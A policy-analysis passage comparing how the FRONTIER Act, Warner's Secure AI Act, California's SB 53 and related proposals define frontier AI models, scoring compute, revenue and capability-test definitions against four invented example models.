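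The proposed FRONTIER Act keeps 10^26 FLOP as the definition of a frontier model. A "very large frontier developer" would also have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess its risk management continuously (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Developers fall into this top tier based on high revenue and AI spending. That spending includes security and evaluation as well as training, whether the company records the cost at once or spreads it over several years.

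The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* supports this design because it uses private specialists' expertise, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing standards and intervenes only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on LessWrong, that official could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. This would guard against a regulator who wanted to cover small companies. Mowshowitz describes an early critic of the bill who had a similar fear, that a regulator could change the thresholds to target open models.

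But the number of frontier models below 10^26 is likely to grow as methods improve, and the Under Secretary could do nothing about them. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would permanently override state laws on the subject, so California couldn't regulate these models either. The Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, and recent evidence makes raising it less useful.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, by contrast, has no compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). It covers any model or combination of models that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. The wording resembles the description in Biden's 2023 order, but a board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write and periodically review the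 tests needed to apply it.

A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, but wouldn't need permission to release it. The fine for refusing access starts at $100,000 a day. King & Spalding found no procedure in the bill for settling a disagreement over test results, a serious omission because the bill's coverage depends on those results.

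Neither bill has got far. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and King & Spalding thought Warner's proposals unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### California's November report

In September 2026, Governor Newsom issued an order asking experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. The subjects included an emergency "kill switch" and independent verification inside the laboratories. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that he also wanted the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53's narrow definition had excluded. He did not ask for a new definition of "frontier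 model."

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom announced it two days later. Neither his announcement nor CalMatters' list of the recommendations mentions a change to the 10^26 threshold. Of the recommendations CalMatters reports, the closest to a change in measurement is that developers should disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

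Accounts also differ on whom the new rules would cover. The Governor of California promises baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. The narrower description is more plausible, since the proposals include continuous outside assessment, which would be unreasonable to require of a company that makes a small translation app.

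The definition will matter more if legislators adopt the new powers, because state officials could then order a developer to halt a model immediately, before any court review. If the law tied that power to SB 53's definition, officials couldn't use it against a frontier model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, whatever the model was doing. The recommendations need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December.

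The California Department of Technology is responsible for the definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In August, none had yet appeared in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the legislature.

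### Scoring the definitions by California's own criteria

SB 53, as set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to consider how early a company can know that the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The department must also consider public comments and similar thresholds elsewhere, and align with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

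Although the section begins with a call for definitions that reflect technological developments and apply to models "at the frontier", none of the listed factors concerns accuracy, meaning whether the law covers the models that could cause a catastrophe. A law that selected models arbitrarily, such as by the first letter of their names, would do well on early notice, simplicity and outside checking.

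The table adds accuracy, meaning how well a definition separates models that need the duties from those that don't. The scores are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Definition | Known early | Simple | Checkable by outsiders | Consistent with other rules | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| SB 1047's expectation clause | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair |
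| General performance on benchmarks | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Company revenue or spending | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
| How well people understand the model | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Untried |
| Low compute threshold, then testing | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |

Compute gets only "fair" for outside checking because companies don't publish their totals, although an auditor could confirm them from records. Benchmarks rate higher because anyone with access to a released model can run a public test. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to check when the questions are secret. They get "good" for accuracy only if testers can make the questions hard enough for the best models.

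The expectation clause is rated "poor" for early notice because borderline companies would have had difficulty knowing in advance whether it covered them, although a leading developer would have known years ahead.

Consistency favours the 10^26 threshold, which three states and the main House bill use. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and found much more agreement on what developers should do than on which models the rules should cover. If Congress passed Warner's bill, consistency would favour a capability definition instead.

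Letting an agency update a definition can make the definition more accurate without changing what it measures, but developers then get less notice. The Reason Foundation, which prefers SB 53 to SB 1047, also wants regular updates, citing a history of efficiency doubling about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer in 2027 would need only about 2 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Most recent estimates put the gains higher, at threefold to sixfold a year.

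### Four models under every definition

Take four invented models:

- **The costly model** took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 but scores only 135 on Epoch AI's index, well below the best model of 2024. Its developer earns $2 billion a year from AI.
- **The efficient model** took 6 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and scores 170, among the best in the world. Its developer also earns $2 billion a year from AI.
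- **The cheap model** dates from 2028. A start-up with $20 million in revenue trained it with 4 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $4.5 million, and it scores the same as o1, the best model of 2024.
- **The adapted model** began as an open model that a large company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and that scores 165. A firm with $10 million in revenue fine-tuned it on legal documents, using 10^22 operations.

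The table shows whether each rule would impose duties on the company that released the model, which for the adapted model is the small firm.

| Rule | Costly | Efficient | Cheap | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 1047, final text | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU presumption | Yes, unless rebutted | Yes | No | No |
| Michigan's spending test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
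| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed line at o1's score | No | Yes | Too close to call | Yes |
| Better than all models deployed for a year | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warner's dangerous-ability test | Probably not | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| Trump's classified hacking test (voluntary) | Probably not | Probably | Probably not | Uncertain |
| Compute above 10^25, then danger tests | Testing only | Yes, if it fails to show it is safe | No | No |
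| Covered until understood | At first | At first | Probably not | Depends on the changes |

The rules classify the costly model differently because some are based on the resources used to train it and others on its capabilities. Covering it is a mistake, but the burden is fairly small because its developer is rich and probably has a safety framework for other models. The EU's rebuttal procedure could correct the mistake, and under a two-stage rule the model would face no further requirements after testing.

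The efficient model shows the main weakness of a 10^26 threshold. SB 53 and the final SB 1047 do not cover it, and the FRONTIER Act would not either, even though it is probably the most dangerous of the four models. Anthropic's proposal covers it, but only because the developer is large. A company with $50 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would have no duties under that proposal if it had trained the same model, though the EU and Michigan rules would still apply.

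Only the May version of SB 1047 clearly covers the model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations in 2028. If methods improve threefold a year, that compute is worth about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 terms, more than enough to expect the model to match the bill's 2024 benchmark. Whether the model should be covered depends on whether models at o1's level still cause serious harm by 2028. The result of a knowledge-based test depends directly on this, while a score fixed in 2024 can't reflect it.

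The rules differ on who is responsible for the adapted model. The EU leaves the duties with the original developer because the small firm used far less than a third of the original compute, and SB 1047 did so because the model was a modified copy. SB 53's wording can be read either way. Rules based purely on performance apply to the finished model, regardless of who paid for its abilities. Under Warner's bill, if the small firm counts as the model's provider, it might have to give the National Security Agency a copy of its contract-reading assistant three weeks before launch.

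Leaving the duties with the original developer is fairer in this case, since the firm added nothing dangerous. It works less well if a small firm uses the same 10^22 operations to remove the model's safeguards or teach it to write malware. A compute-based rule for modifications would treat the two firms the same. A better rule would exempt small modifications in general but require testing for any that remove safeguards or add training in a dangerous subject.
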